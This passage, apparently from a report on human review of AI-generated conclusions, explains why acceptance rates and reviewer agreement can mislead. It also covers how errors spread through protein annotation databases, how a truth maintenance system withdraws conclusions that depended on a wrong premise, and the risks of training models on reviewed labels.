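Managers often look at the share of conclusions that reviewers accept, because they can measure it without an audit. This share equals pm + (1 − p)(1 − f), and very different values of p, m and f can produce the same result. In each row of this invented example, the reviewer accepts 95% of conclusions.

| Situation | Wrong before review (p) | Wrong ones accepted (m) | Correct ones rejected (f) | Wrong among accepted |
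|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good system, careful reviewer | 5% | 10% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Very good system, poor reviewer | 1% | 70% | 4.7% | 0.7% |
| Poor system, poor reviewer | 20% | 80% | 1.3% | 17% |

A high acceptance rate is therefore not evidence that the AI system is good or that the reviewer is careless. A sudden change in the rate is more informative, because it means that the system, the documents or the reviewers have changed.

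Agreement between reviewers can mislead in a similar way. Two people who each accept 95% of conclusions at random will agree 90.5% of the time. Cohen's *kappa* corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement, A, with the agreement expected by chance, E:

κ = (A − E) / (1 − E)

For these two reviewers, A and E are both 90.5%, so kappa is zero.

Kappa does not correct for the influence of a suggestion that both reviewers saw. Suppose an AI system answers yes to some questions and no to others, and two reviewers copy every answer. They agree perfectly, so kappa is 1, even if a fifth of the answers are wrong. Agreement is better evidence of quality if the reviewers answered before seeing the suggestion, but the two people who checked each report for the emissions dataset could both see GPT-4's figures.

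### How one wrong premise spreads

People often use an accepted conclusion as a premise for another. In the invented batch, about 3.4% of accepted figures are wrong. If an analyst adds them up ten at a time and the errors are independent, about 29% of the totals will contain at least one wrong figure.

Some errors nearly cancel out in totals but distort a later analysis. In an early Swedish study that Lyberg describes, only 40% of the apparent moves between broad occupational groups were real. The rest came from coding errors, which made the labour market look much more mobile than it was.

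Schnoes and colleagues found signs that annotation errors spread by copying. One database listed a protein as a mandelate racemase, although its sequence suggested a different enzyme. Eleven very similar proteins had the same name, probably because the error had been copied. When the researchers later rechecked 111 annotations they had found to be wrong, only three had been corrected, and a fourth protein no longer had a listed function.

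The database was hard to correct for two reasons. It was partly an archive, so the annotations belonged to the scientists who had submitted them. Many annotations also lacked a reference to their source, so nobody could trace an error back to its origin or forward to its copies.

### Withdrawing what depended on it

*A Truth Maintenance System* (Jon Doyle, 1979) describes a program that records how statements depend on each other. For each statement, the program stores one or more *justifications*, which list the other statements it depends on. A statement is "in" if at least one of its justifications currently holds, and "out" otherwise. When a statement switches between "in" and "out", the program updates everything that depends on it.

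Suppose a reviewer used an old chart to confirm that the Northern division is part of Aldor Group, the invented company from earlier, but Aldor had already sold the division. The last column shows what happens when someone withdraws that premise.

| Statement | Justification | After the correction |
|---|---|---|
| A. The Leeds plant is part of the Northern division | List of sites | In |
| B. The Northern division is part of Aldor Group | Old company chart | Out |
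| C. The Leeds plant is part of Aldor Group | A and B | Out |
| D. The Leeds plant emitted 4,000 tonnes | The plant's report | In |
| E. Aldor emitted 30,000 tonnes | C, D and figures for other plants | Out |
| F. Aldor missed its target of 28,000 tonnes | E | Out |
| G. Aldor has premises in Leeds | C, or separately an office lease | In |

C follows from A and B, and the sum in E is right, so a reviewer who checked only those steps would have found nothing wrong. Excluding the Leeds plant, Aldor emitted 26,000 tonnes and met its target. G stays in because the lease supports it even without B.

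"Out" means that a statement currently lacks support, though it may still be true. The program keeps the old justifications, so if B turns out to be right, C, E and F can return without anyone deriving them again. Doyle's system also rejects circular support, so two database entries that cite each other would both go out once their only outside source was withdrawn.

This scheme suits heuristic conclusions less well, because losing one piece of evidence may weaken a conclusion without removing all its support. A program can then send the conclusion back to a reviewer instead of withdrawing it. If thousands of conclusions depend on the premise, reviewers can start with those where an error would do the most harm.

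The Gene Ontology has some of the necessary links. Users can trace its evolutionary inferences to the experiments behind them, but generally can't do this for electronic annotations. The curators also reopen old decisions when an experiment contradicts an annotation or when they revise a term. When they replaced a group of vague terms about histones, the proteins that DNA wraps around, they reviewed more than 2,000 annotations by hand.

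A conclusion may need reopening even if the original reviewer did everything right. *Key challenges for the creation and maintenance of specialist protein resources* gives the example of lysozyme, an enzyme that breaks down bacterial cell walls. Biochemists accepted one account of how it works for decades, until new evidence in 2001 favoured another. If a database had stored the reasons for the old account, its curators could find the entries that relied on that account.

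### When confirmed conclusions become training data

Engineers often train new AI systems on conclusions that people have accepted. Random errors in these data mostly make training less effective, but systematic errors are more harmful because a model can learn them as if they were facts. Withdrawing a wrong conclusion from the database does not remove its influence on a model already trained on it.

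*GAC-BiT-CNN* (2026) describes a model that predicts whether a protein is a methyltransferase, a type of enzyme. Only 5.7% of the positive examples used for training and testing came from reviewed entries. The paper warns that if automatic methods copied errors into the rest, the model could partly learn to reproduce those methods.

Testing a model on data from the same source as its training data can hide errors in the labels. Suppose 10% of the labels are wrong in a consistent way. A model that learns the error will score 100%, although it is right only 90% of the time, while a model that is always right will score 90%.

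Predictions can also become the next model's training data. *Deep Prior Framework* (2026) used a set of models to label 38.6 million unreviewed proteins and suggests training more powerful models on the labels. It kept only labels with a score of at least 0.999, which were right about 95.6% of the time on test data. If each protein had one label and the same rate held, about 1.7 million labels would be wrong. The number could be higher if the unreviewed proteins are harder to label than the test cases. The paper also suggests using the labels to choose proteins for laboratory tests, which is safer because an experiment can correct a wrong label.

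Confirmed conclusions can also determine the rewards a model receives in training. Aleksander and colleagues describe rBio, a biology model that receives rewards when its answers agree with the Gene Ontology. If an annotation is wrong, the model gets a reward for repeating the error.

Human approval does not necessarily make a label independent of the AI system that suggested it. In the invented batch, all 885 accepted conclusions are the AI system's answers, and training on them would reinforce the 30 that are wrong. If the records show what each reviewer saw, engineers can give more weight to answers that people reached independently and can include reviewers' corrections. They should keep the master set out of the training data, because a model trained on those answers will do better on that set than on new cases.
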